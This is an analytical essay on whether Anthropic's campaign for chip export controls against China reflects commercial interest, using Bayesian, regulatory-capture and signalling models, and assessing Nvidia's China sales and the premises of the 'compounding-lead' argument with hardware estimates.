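It's harder to say whether the refusal was a costly signal, meaning an action that would not have been worthwhile for a company without the motive it claims. At 2025 sales, avoiding the price cut in the earlier worked example would have been worth about $140 million a year, less than even the low estimate of what Anthropic gave up. At 2026 sales, it would be worth $1.7 billion. A lab that expected to grow that fast might have accepted the smaller loss to gain credibility in Washington, though its sales to Chinese-owned companies would presumably have grown too.

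Lost revenue also overstates lost profit if other customers are waiting. Anthropic had been limiting how much its heaviest users could do in the summer of 2025, so it probably sold some of the freed computing power to other customers quickly. The policy also helped Anthropic commercially by making distillation harder for companies such as Alibaba. They could no longer sign up as customers and would have to try to get access through fake accounts or intermediaries.

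The refusal is therefore modest evidence against the charge. It shows that Anthropic would accept some cost to keep its own products from Chinese companies. A lab that only wanted to handicap its competitors would have little need to do that. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had published the figure in audited accounts, or had given up the revenue when it had spare chips and no other customers for them.

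Anthropic gave up even less by leaving ITI. It no longer shares in the association's lobbying on other issues, but it can afford its own lobbyists, and leaving drew publicity to its position.

### Whether Anthropic's position moved

Anthropic did not wait for Chinese competitors to appear before raising the Chinese threat, as a company protecting its business might have. In July 2023, the month DeepSeek was founded, Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that the United States had to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to chips and the models themselves. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, three months before DeepSeek released its R1 model, argued that democracies should block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.

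After these early statements, Amodei's requests became more detailed and more frequent in 2025 and 2026, as one would expect if he were protecting Anthropic's business. But in those years Washington also allowed sales of the H20 and then the H200, and AI became more capable. Someone who feared a Chinese lead would have campaigned harder for those reasons, so the increase is weak evidence for either motive over the other.

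Anthropic's share offering is equally hard to interpret. The company left ITI a month before it published its S-1. A company about to sell shares might campaign harder against Chinese competition to reassure investors, or it might keep quiet to avoid another fight with the White House. Anthropic kept to the position it had taken before it filed.

Investors may think that Anthropic's profits depend on chip export controls. *Nvidia's shocking U-turn is bad news for Anthropic* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares fell when Nvidia reinstated Huang, even as other technology shares rose. Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, thinks Huang's return may help Chinese labs get better chips and may strengthen open-weight competitors. She also says investors may simply have preferred chipmakers to companies that sell AI software. One day's trading in a newly listed company isn't enough to tell which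 explanation is right. Olson suggests that Anthropic's founders may need to soften their approach to Washington now that they have public shareholders. If they do, and chip controls are among the first things they stop talking about, that would be useful evidence for the charge.

Anthropic's conduct is more informative on the occasions when it had a new reason to drop the subject. Nvidia promised to invest in the company in November 2025, and two months later Amodei publicly attacked the H200 sales. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's newest models gave it a reason to want the government's export powers kept narrow, but in July, less than a month after the order ended, Amodei asked for stricter controls on chips. He might have judged that neither Nvidia nor the government would retaliate, but staying silent would have been safer both times.

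Anthropic did compromise on another question, whether to take money from authoritarian governments. In July 2025 Wired published a memo in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from Gulf states. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators, and wrote that it was difficult to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested two months later. In the same memo, Amodei said he still opposed large training clusters in the Middle East and H20 sales to China, because control of the hardware could give such governments military power.

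The memo shows that a need for money can change what Anthropic does, and that Amodei knows it. It also shows that he drew the line at chips when writing to his own employees. Although the memo later leaked, he was explaining an embarrassing decision to people who could object to it, so it is better evidence of his views than a post written for Congress. He may have expected a leak, though, and written with the public in mind.

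### Nvidia's halt and Huang's return

Nvidia had begun shipping H200 chips to China before Huang resigned on 12 November 2026. In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that these exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). They made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended that month. The main obstacle was Beijing, which in August was letting the chips in only case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

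Sales then picked up to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, an annual rate of almost $10 billion, or about a fifth of the $50 billion market Huang had described. But around 600,000 more H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report carried in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia left such sales out of its next-quarter forecast. The same day, it announced a committee of directors to oversee export controls and national security, and its chairman, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according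 to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

Huang may personally have kept the Chinese sales going, as the timing suggests, but Nvidia also had business reasons to stop. Beijing was blocking most of the chips, the Commerce Department had just issued its new licensing rule, and Congress was investigating the company. Nvidia had already written off $0.4 billion on H200s in the first half of its fiscal year, when Chinese restrictions kept it from selling all the chips it had licences for, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). A company that had called these sales good for America stopped making them when they became difficult and politically damaging. A self-interested company would do that, but one that sincerely believed in the sales might have paused for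 the same reasons.

Huang's return on 23 November helps a little to distinguish between the explanations. If his conviction had been driving the shipments, they should have resumed once he was back. Nvidia had announced no resumption by early December, and on 30 November it expanded its compliance programme, promising to monitor more than 100,000 of its processors in data centres. Two weeks is too short to conclude much, especially with Congress watching. Washington had also become less receptive. *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026) reports that the government put Megaspeed and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba on its trade blacklist on the day Nvidia reinstated him.

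Huang kept making the same argument even though the shipments had not resumed. On 1 December the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Select Committee on China questioned him behind closed doors for more than 11 hours. In his prepared remarks he accepted that national security required some limits on sales, but he repeated his warning that shutting Nvidia out of China would help Huawei.

The committees wanted to know whether Jensen Huang's relationship with the former Megaspeed executive had affected Nvidia's business or American policy. Moolenaar had said he wanted to learn how she "influenced Nvidia's philosophy". Huang denied sharing confidential information with her, according to CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing* (2026). Nvidia's large financial interest in selling to China is enough to explain why Huang argued for it, even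 without her influence.

Huang's account of smuggling has changed more than his argument. In 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he told the committees on 1 December that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it. Asked repeatedly whether he stood by the 2025 statement, he pointed to Nvidia's compliance procedures. Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* that two days later he acknowledged the smuggling to the Senate under oath.

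The denial suited Nvidia while the government was deciding how tightly to control its exports, and Huang dropped it when a false answer could have brought criminal charges. He may also have learned more by then. According to Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, Huang's defence is that Nvidia did not know its chips were being diverted, and a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department letters that would show what the government had told the company.

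The committee's summary is hostile. Its Republican majority wrote it within hours of the interview, though the committees released the full transcript on 4 December. According to the summary, Huang also said he was not familiar with the military uses of Nvidia's technology, did not know that the Chinese military used its chips, and would defer to the government on such matters. In April, he had told Dwarkesh Patel that giving up the Chinese market damaged national security.

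## How far should an interest lower trust in a claim?

The companies' conduct does not fully reveal their motives. This uncertainty matters for the claims that people have to take on a company's word, but not for those that come with reasons anyone can examine.

### Arguments and testimony

An argument gives reasons for a conclusion. When Amodei argues that China makes too few chips to overtake the United States without American ones, a reader can look up estimates of China's chip output and judge whether the conclusion follows. The answer would be the same if Huang had made the argument. Accepting testimony means believing something because the speaker says so. If a lab reports that an unreleased model does much of its researchers' work, an outsider who believes this is trusting the lab to be honest and to have measured correctly.

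The genetic fallacy is rejecting an idea because of where it came from. One form is the circumstantial ad hominem, which is dismissing what people say because it serves their interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of industrialists whose studies show that their factories pollute within the legal limits. The studies may be sound even though they are self-serving. But a reader who can't visit the factory has to trust that the owners took the measurements properly, so even in this example the conclusion depends partly on their word.

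Accusing someone of bias can therefore be reasonable. In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, Hitchcock describes a climate scientist's slide claiming that people with much to lose backed almost all criticism of climate predictions. The scientist agreed that he meant it as a warning to read such criticism very carefully. Hitchcock considers this legitimate but thinks it would be a mistake to treat the bias as proof that the critics are wrong. *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* points out that someone who doubts a statement made on a person's say-so is responding to a statement, not an argument.

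Douglas Walton, a philosopher who wrote many books on fallacies, similarly argued in *Case Study of the Use of a Circumstantial Ad Hominem* that a proper ad hominem attacks the speaker's credibility, and that many such attacks are reasonable. In *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, Krabbe and Walton (1993) imagine that Wilma says reports about acid rain are exaggerated, and Bob points out that she sits on the board of a coal company. Krabbe and Walton think Bob's point is fair and puts the burden on Wilma, but that it should not end the discussion. If it did, she could say nothing about acid rain, because if she called it a serious problem, Bob could ask why she works for a coal company. She can respond by admitting the interest and citing an independent investigation.

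Amodei is in much the same position. When he says that advanced AI is dangerous, critics call the warning marketing or ask why he builds the technology, and if he said AI was safe, they could call that marketing too. Like Wilma, he can answer best with evidence that his company did not produce. Anthropic did this in its 2025 filing by citing Singaporean prosecutors on chip smuggling.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, some philosophers, called reductionists, think a listener needs positive reasons to consider a speaker reliable, while non-reductionists think a listener may believe what people say unless there is reason to doubt it. The dispute makes little difference here because both groups agree that a good reason for doubt, if left unanswered, removes the justification for believing someone, and a large financial stake is at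 least some reason for doubt.

### What an interested party's word is worth

Probability theory can show how much to discount a biased speaker. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, apply Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief given new evidence. A listener estimates how likely the speaker would be to make the claim if it were true and if it were false. The higher the first probability relative to the second, the more the claim should raise the listener's belief.

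Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that chip export controls serve American security, and then learns that an expert with no stake supports them. The expert could be wrong, so suppose there is an 80% chance they would support the controls if the controls serve security, and a 20% chance if they don't. In 200 such cases, the controls would serve security in 100. The expert would support them in 80 of those cases and in 20 of the other 100. The controls serve security in 80 of the 100 cases where the expert supports them, so the person's belief should rise to 80%.

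If a lab that profits from the controls replaces the expert, it would support them with probability 0.95 when they serve security and 0.7 when they don't. Across 100 cases of each kind, the lab supports the controls in 95 plus 70, or 165. They serve security in 95 of those, or about 58%. The table applies the same method to other speakers, always with a starting belief of 50%. All the probabilities in it are invented.

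| What the listener learns | Probability if the controls serve security | Probability if they don't | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disinterested expert supports them | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% |
| A lab that profits from them supports them | 0.95 | 0.7 | 58% |
| A lab that would support them regardless does so | 0.95 | 0.95 | 50% |
| Nvidia opposes them | 0.7 | 0.95 | 42% |
| A lab that profits from them does not support them | 0.05 | 0.3 | 14% |

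A lab's commercial interest in export controls makes its support for them weaker evidence that they work, but doesn't make that support evidence that they fail. It would be evidence of failure only if the lab were more likely to support the controls when they fail than when they work. Commercial interest gives the lab no reason to do that, because the lab, like the government, gains only if the controls slow Chinese labs.

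Nvidia's opposition deserves the same discount. On these numbers, it would by itself lower the belief from 50% to 42%. Someone who knew only that Anthropic supports the controls and Nvidia opposes them would stay at 50%, because the two positions cancel out.

The last row is a problem for Anthropic's side because OpenAI hasn't campaigned for the controls. If OpenAI profited from them as plainly as Anthropic does, its silence would be strong evidence that they don't work. But its other interests could keep it quiet even if the controls work, so 14% is far too low. Still, anyone who counts Anthropic's support as evidence for the controls should also take OpenAI's lack of support into account.

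Much of the dispute over Anthropic's sincerity is about the 0.7 probability that it would support useless controls. If that probability were 0.4, the lab's support would raise the belief that the controls work to about 70%. The calculation is the same whether a lab that backs useless controls is lying or has talked itself into a convenient belief. People who already fear a Chinese lead may be more likely to join Anthropic, where they then own shares and work with colleagues who agree with them, so their support for controls could be poor evidence even if they are all sincere.

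The same may be true of Huang. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, Zvi Mowshowitz accuses him of caring only about selling chips to China, but also thinks Huang really doesn't grasp how far AI could go. If so, Huang sincerely holds a belief that is worth a lot of money to Nvidia.

Mowshowitz owns Nvidia shares and wants the company's chip sales to China stopped. People who speak against their own interest are usually more credible, because they have less reason to say something false. But he also thinks that chips made for China would currently otherwise go to American buyers. If he is right, the controls cost Nvidia's shareholders little, and his support for them is less of a sacrifice than it looks.

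A company adds no evidence by repeating a claim. If one disinterested expert's view would raise belief in the claim from 50% to 80%, a second expert who reached the same view separately would raise it to about 94%, but one who merely copied the first would leave it at 80%. Amodei's essays, posts and interviews on chips are likewise closer to one piece of testimony than to a dozen.

### Industries that ask for rules

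Economists have long suspected that companies lobby for rules that suit them. George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly benefits that industry. His article became the standard source for the idea of regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in it.

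Stigler listed four favours that industries seek from government: subsidies, barriers to new competitors, rules that affect substitutes and complements, and fixed prices. Butter producers, he wrote, want to suppress margarine and encourage people to bake bread. A lab that sells closed models similarly has reason to want fewer Chinese open-weight models and cheaper compute, and chip export controls might lead to both.

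Stigler's best example for the chip dispute is the American quota on oil imports, which cost the public $5 billion or more a year. Its defenders said that it protected national security. Stigler replied that a tariff would have served the same purpose more cheaply, because the treasury would have kept the profits from shutting out foreign oil. The choice of a quota therefore suggested that it was meant to benefit the oil companies.

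The chip controls do better on the same test. The government's 25% share of H200 revenue works rather like a tariff, in that it raises money but China still gets the chips. If the danger is how much compute China has, the government has to limit the number of chips.

Stigler also found commercial motives in the details of rules. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. A truck does the same damage to a road however many stations it serves. When he compared weight limits across the states, he found looser limits where trucks competed less with railways and where farms had more trucks. Limits were also looser where the roads were better, so the laws apparently reflected the public's interest in protecting roads as well as the railways' interest in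 limiting competition.

Stigler's "as a rule" goes too far, according to a critique in ProMarket, and later economists softened it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes Sam Peltzman's milder view that rules can make drugs or banks safer while also favouring large companies. By the same reasoning, Anthropic could profit from the chip controls without the controls being a sham.

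Bruce Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists grew out of his job reviewing proposed regulations for the government in the late 1970s. As he recalls in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he expected companies to welcome his attacks on expensive rules, but some were afraid he would succeed. He concluded that they wanted the rules as protection from competition.

Yandle refined the theory in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, which observes that commercial supporters usually care more about a rule's details than its principle. Bootleggers want liquor shops shut on Sundays but would never support a ban on Sunday drinking. His main example is the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required costly scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, even those that burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of dirty coal, who might have lost customers under a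 simple limit on pollution.

Some of the policies Anthropic has backed go against its commercial interest, while others seem to favour business interests. The AI Diffusion Rule, which it supported, also restricted exports of the most capable closed models' parameters. Supporting that restriction was a small sacrifice, since Anthropic sells only access to its models. Its wish to see AI infrastructure built "by American firms" seems to serve business interests more than security, since a secure data centre in Texas could have a Dutch owner.

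Yandle also described bootleggers in "Baptist costumes", such as the corn growers who defended their ethanol subsidy in 1998 as a remedy for global warming. A costume implies pretence, but in Anthropic's case the bootleggers and the Baptists may be the same people, who want the controls for both commercial and moral reasons and could not say how much each matters.

### Advice from a biased adviser

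Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that bias limits how precise an adviser can be when the listener cannot check the advice and the adviser loses nothing by giving it.

Suppose the danger of selling chips to China is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and the government wants controls exactly as strict as the danger requires. A lab knows the danger but wants the controls to be 0.1 stricter. If the government believed the lab's figures, the lab would add 0.1 to them. The government would learn to subtract 0.1, the lab would exaggerate more, and exact figures would soon be useless.

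The lab can still report honestly if its report is less precise. It says "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The government then sets controls at the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the danger is exactly 0.3, the lab would like controls of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. Below 0.3 it prefers the response to "low", and above 0.3 the response to "high", so it has no reason to mislead. But if the lab wanted controls at least 0.25 stricter than the government did, the government could learn nothing even from a report this rough.

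In this model, the government can infer from a lab's support that the danger is not small, but not how large it is. Amodei's comparison of chip sales with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" should change a listener's estimate of the danger no more than a plain statement of support would. Likewise, Huang's prediction of "a horrible outcome" if DeepSeek launched on Huawei's chips first should count for no more than a plain statement of opposition.

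The limits apply only to claims that the listener cannot check. A lab that publishes its evidence can be as precise as the evidence allows. Opponents also do some of the checking. Nvidia, which had every reason to look, found the weak examples in Anthropic's filing.

### Signals that cost something

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) sets out the logic of costly signals. In its example, some workers are worth 2 to an employer and others 1, but the employer can't tell them apart. The employer pays 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting that education takes effort equivalent to 1.5 in pay for the less productive workers and 0.75 for the more productive ones. It raises pay by 1, so only the more productive workers get it. The employer can then tell the two groups apart even if the education taught them nothing.

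Anthropic's refusal to serve Chinese-owned companies is the closest thing to such a signal in the dispute. The refusal itself gives a lab that fears the Chinese state something it wants, but a lab that cares only about money has to make up the lost sales some other way. In the earlier worked example, the controls protected $1.7 billion a year of Anthropic's revenue, so to justify losing $200 million a year, a purely commercial lab would have to believe that its refusal raised the chance of getting the controls by about 12 percentage points.

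That is a lot to expect from one company's gesture, so the signal has some force. It has less than the figure suggests, because the company may have lost much less in profit and its refusal also hindered distillation.

Even a perfect signal would show only that Anthropic believes what it says. The company's interests could still have shaped those beliefs.

### What outsiders can check

The compounding-lead argument is partly argument and partly testimony, and the labs' interest matters most where outsiders have least to examine.

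| Part of the argument | What outsiders can examine | What rests largely on the labs' word |
|---|---|---|
| China makes too few advanced chips | Equipment sales, trade records, finished chips | Very little |
| More compute produces better models | Scores of released models, estimates of the compute behind them | Exact compute and methods for closed models |
| American models are ahead | Tests of released models | What unreleased models can do |
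| AI speeds up AI research | Trials outside the labs, published research | The speed-up inside the labs |
| A lead lasts and brings military power | The history of earlier technologies, how armies adopt new ones | Private forecasts of AI progress |

Anthropic has no special knowledge of Chinese chip factories, and research firms such as Rhodium Group can estimate the factories' output independently. Anyone can pay to test a released closed model or download an open-weight one. Published scores can mislead because developers can tune a model to a well-known test, as Amodei accused DeepSeek of doing, but evaluators can get around this by writing new questions.

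The speed-up in research is much harder to check. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, discusses OpenAI's account of three engineers who built a software product without writing any code by hand. OpenAI says that for a time the team spent every Friday clearing up "AI slop". That admission is easier to believe than the claim of success because it doesn't help OpenAI sell its models, but OpenAI is the source of both.

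Honest people can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In an early 2025 trial, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, randomly assigned which tasks 16 experienced programmers would do with AI and which without. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. Today's models are far better, so the trial can't show how much AI speeds up research now, but it does show why a lab's impression of its own productivity is weak evidence.

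Outsiders have sometimes been able to check an unreleased model. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, worked with Anthropic's Mythos, and a software maker can confirm for itself whether a reported security flaw is real. Ding read Mozilla's account as a wake-up call, but also as a sign that many of its systems were already fairly well defended. But outsiders would need Anthropic or its suppliers to confirm Huang's claim to Patel that Mythos was trained with a "fairly mundane" amount of compute.

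An evaluator with access can verify what a particular model does in a particular test, but can't easily tell whether the lab is holding back a better one. To measure how much the newest AI speeds up research, the evaluator would have to randomly assign the lab's real tasks to researchers with and without it, then judge the quality of the results. The evaluator would also need funding from someone other than the lab, and the right to publish unfavorable results without losing access.

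The labs have little claim to be believed as experts on the last part of the argument, which concerns how quickly armies can adopt AI. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that a government could put new military AI capabilities into the field in "weeks, not years". Ding, who wrote a book on how general-purpose technologies spread, replies that electricity took decades to transform armies. Both have a stake in their claims, Anthropic a financial one and Ding a reputational one, but historians and soldiers are at least as qualified as people who train models to judge how armies adopt technology.

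### The missing critics

Two weeks after Anthropic's paper appeared, Ding was surprised by how little debate it had caused. He wrote that many people were better qualified than he was to criticise it, but that many of them "are now working for Anthropic" or hope to. Those already there included several former Biden administration officials who had shaped AI policy.

He gives no count and names nobody who kept quiet in the hope of a job, so that part of his remark is a guess about motives, much like the self-interest charge. But if he is right, the silence of experts is weaker evidence than it seems.

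Suppose there is a 50% chance that the paper contains a serious flaw, and an 80% chance that an independent expert who saw one would speak up. If that expert says nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 17%. If an expert who hoped to work at Anthropic would have only a 20% chance of speaking up, the chance of a flaw falls only to about 44% when that expert says nothing.

The views of people who have already joined Anthropic still have some value. Some of the former officials may have joined because they had long agreed with the company, and an Anthropic salary could not have influenced what they wrote before they were hired. Their agreement now adds little to that earlier writing. However sincere they are, hiring them also leaves fewer people who might review the company's claims from outside. Grants from funders with ties to Anthropic can reduce their number further.

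Experts such as Mueller and Ding have attacked the controls in public. Ding has a university post and lets readers choose whether to pay for his newsletter. Nvidia can afford to hire experts too. Ding's comparison of Anthropic to a church is an attack on the speaker, but he also disputes seven of the paper's assumptions one by one. He partly concedes one of them, because Chinese law may require labs to tell the government about security flaws that their models find. Readers can check those objections without knowing who employs him.

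## Does the compounding-lead argument stand without its authors?

The fullest statement of the compounding-lead argument is Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published on 14 May 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* noted that the paper appeared during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip controls. Anthropic may profit if people believe the paper, but outsiders can check much of the argument.

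### Five premises and a forecast

Amodei had sketched the argument in his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek. He expected AI that was smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027. Because AI can help to build better AI, he thought a temporary lead might become a lasting one. The 2026 paper develops the idea, which comes down to five premises:

1. Compute limits Chinese labs. They have talent, energy and data, but too few advanced chips.
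2. More compute yields better algorithms, because labs discover them by running experiments.
3. AI does more and more of this research, so each improvement brings the next one sooner.
4. The lead does not leak away through distillation, smuggling or rented chips.
5. Chip export controls widen the gap by more than they spur China to make its own chips.

Anthropic concludes that the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead". With that lead, if American labs reached a capability in 2028, China would not reach it until 2029 or 2030. The paper gives no calculation for the 12 to 24 months.

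Anthropic wants the government to make the fourth premise true. By its own account, much of the American advantage now reaches Chinese labs, which have kept up by getting round the controls and copying American models. In the paper's bad scenario for 2028, those labs are still only a few months behind, roughly as they are today.

### A small model of leading and copying

A simple model shows how much depends on that leak. Let A be the leader's capability and B the follower's. The leader's capability grows at a rate g. The follower's own work gives it a growth rate f, and copying closes the gap between the two at a rate c:

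dA/dt = gA

dB/dt = fB + c(A − B)

If the leader's growth rate g is higher than the follower's own growth rate f, and the follower copies at some rate c above zero, the follower settles at c/(c + g − f) of the leader's level, wherever it started. The follower's lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, which is ln(1 + (g − f)/c)/g years. Copying here covers every way the leader's progress reaches the follower, including distillation, published research and engineers who change jobs.

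All the rates in the table are per year, and all are invented.

| Leader's growth (g) | Follower's own growth (f) | Copying (c) | Follower's level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 67% of the leader's | about 5 months |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 29% | about 15 months |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% | about 8 months |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 40% | under 4 months |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 12% | about 9 months |

With no copying, the lag in the first row would grow by half a year every year without limit, as the word "compounding" suggests. Any steady copying limits the lag, and the maximum depends largely on the rate of copying.

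In the third row, the follower makes no progress of its own but trails by only eight months. At that rate of copying, chip controls could not produce a 12-month lead just by slowing Chinese labs' own research. They would have to slow the copying too. Anthropic thinks they might, because a lab needs a certain amount of compute to distill a model effectively.

In the fourth row, where research is faster, the leader improves about twentyfold a year instead of less than threefold. The follower drops from 67% to 40% of the leader's level, but its lag shrinks because the leader covered the distance between them in less time. AI-run research could therefore increase the American lead in capability while reducing it in months. The months matter to someone who needs time to patch software before an attacker gets the same model, while someone who expects the two countries' systems to meet in a conflict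 cares more about the difference in capability.

The model unrealistically treats capability as a single number and keeps the rates fixed. It can't predict the American lead, but it shows which facts matter most.

### Are Chinese labs short of chips?

Some Chinese executives say limited access to compute is holding them back. Anthropic quotes one at a large Chinese cloud company, who called the effect of getting export-controlled American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. In his interview with Huang, Patel cited the founder of DeepSeek and the leaders of Alibaba's Qwen team as saying compute was their bottleneck. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reported similarly sober views in January.

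A chip shortage is a convenient excuse for a lab that trails its competitors. But these executives also had some reason to keep quiet, because they were contradicting Chinese officials and state media, who call the controls futile.

Huawei's conduct supports the same conclusion. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that the company had put off selling its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home.

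The best outside figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. It has taken grants from Open Philanthropy, whose main funder invested in Anthropic, so it isn't wholly independent, but it publishes its methods. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the processing power of 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips, with the processing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% under the estimates most favourable to Huawei. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put the gap at roughly 25 times.

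Epoch has also estimated the computing power of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used the number and size of the rooftop cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much heat they could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could draw. They then inferred which chips were there from Epoch's own estimates of Huawei's chip sales, assuming four months between sale and installation. They estimated that the campus had the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Huawei campus will have the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

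One campus isn't representative of a country, though Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. A bigger limitation is that Chinese labs also use Nvidia chips, bought, smuggled or rented abroad. Rhodium Group counts all the compute that Chinese firms can access and finds a sixfold American advantage, far smaller than the gap between Huawei and Nvidia.

Huang rejects the premise because he thinks China can use its cheap energy to run more of its weaker chips. He told Patel that China could connect four or ten times as many chips and had fully powered data centres standing empty. He also argued that chips made with China's older 7-nanometre process were about as good as Nvidia's Hopper generation, and that most of today's models were trained on Hopper.

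Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips at high speed, while Nvidia's comparable rack links 72, and Epoch considers this the area where Huawei competes best. But this approach requires more chips, and Huawei makes about a quarter as many as Nvidia. It would need about 26 times its 2026 output to match Nvidia's total computing power.

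According to Epoch, a shortage of high-speed memory is holding Huawei back. Huawei has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. Cheap electricity doesn't help with that. China may also have fewer empty data centres than Huang suggests. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) mapped more than 1,000 Chinese data centres in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* and called the belief that they are empty a lazy assumption. They put China's total capacity at over 24 gigawatts and America's at 56.

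Huang himself told Patel that the United States had "100x more" compute than anywhere else in the world. He was presumably exaggerating, but the claim is hard to reconcile with the idea that China has plenty of compute.

There is better evidence for his side. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, relays a report that Z.ai, a Chinese lab on the US trade blacklist, has finished a gigawatt site that uses only Chinese chips and switched part of it on. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. If Meituan is right, Chinese hardware can train a very large model. Even so, 50,000 of the chips that fill most of Horinger would equal only about 38,000 H100s.

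Huang falls back on the claim that China long ago passed the amount of compute needed for a dangerous model, so further sales change little. Patel replied that there is no such threshold. A lab that can train a model capable of hacking still needs chips to run it, and a million copies are more dangerous than a thousand. This reason for withholding chips doesn't depend on compounding, because it would hold even if the two countries' models were equally good.

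### Does compute find better algorithms?

Huang and Anthropic both think better algorithms drive AI progress, but they disagree about where those algorithms come from. Huang says chips improve by about 25% a year through better manufacturing, while good computer science can bring a tenfold gain. He thinks most progress in AI has come from algorithms and that a shortage of compute has made Chinese researchers cleverer, citing DeepSeek as an example.

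Anthropic answers that algorithms are no substitute for compute, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. A lab with ten times the compute can try more ideas, and at a larger scale. The lab with more chips then gains more from a better algorithm.

Both accounts can be partly true, since a shortage can push engineers to use compute more efficiently while leaving them unable to test their more ambitious ideas. Neither side measures how many discoveries a given amount of compute produces. The closest support from outside the labs comes from Lennart Heim of RAND, a research organisation, who wrote that a compute advantage "compounds into a broader economic advantage over time" (quoted in Hanso, 2025). But Heim was giving a judgement, and it was about the economy rather than discoveries. The second premise therefore has the least independent evidence behind it.

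### How much research can AI do?

OpenAI has published more than anyone else about AI doing AI research. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents had become the equivalent of a research intern, able to carry out well-defined tasks under a person's direction. By mid-August, according to Fortune (2026), the agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for each day a human researcher worked. That figure measures effort, which can include time spent on useless work.

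The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is more informative because it measures success. In October the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the harder programming tasks involved in serving models to users.

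OpenAI sells these agents, needs investors to believe in them, and chose and scored the tasks itself. But it doesn't campaign for chip controls, so it had no reason to tailor the figures to Anthropic's argument. It also conceded in September that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't be as fast as these measures suggest.

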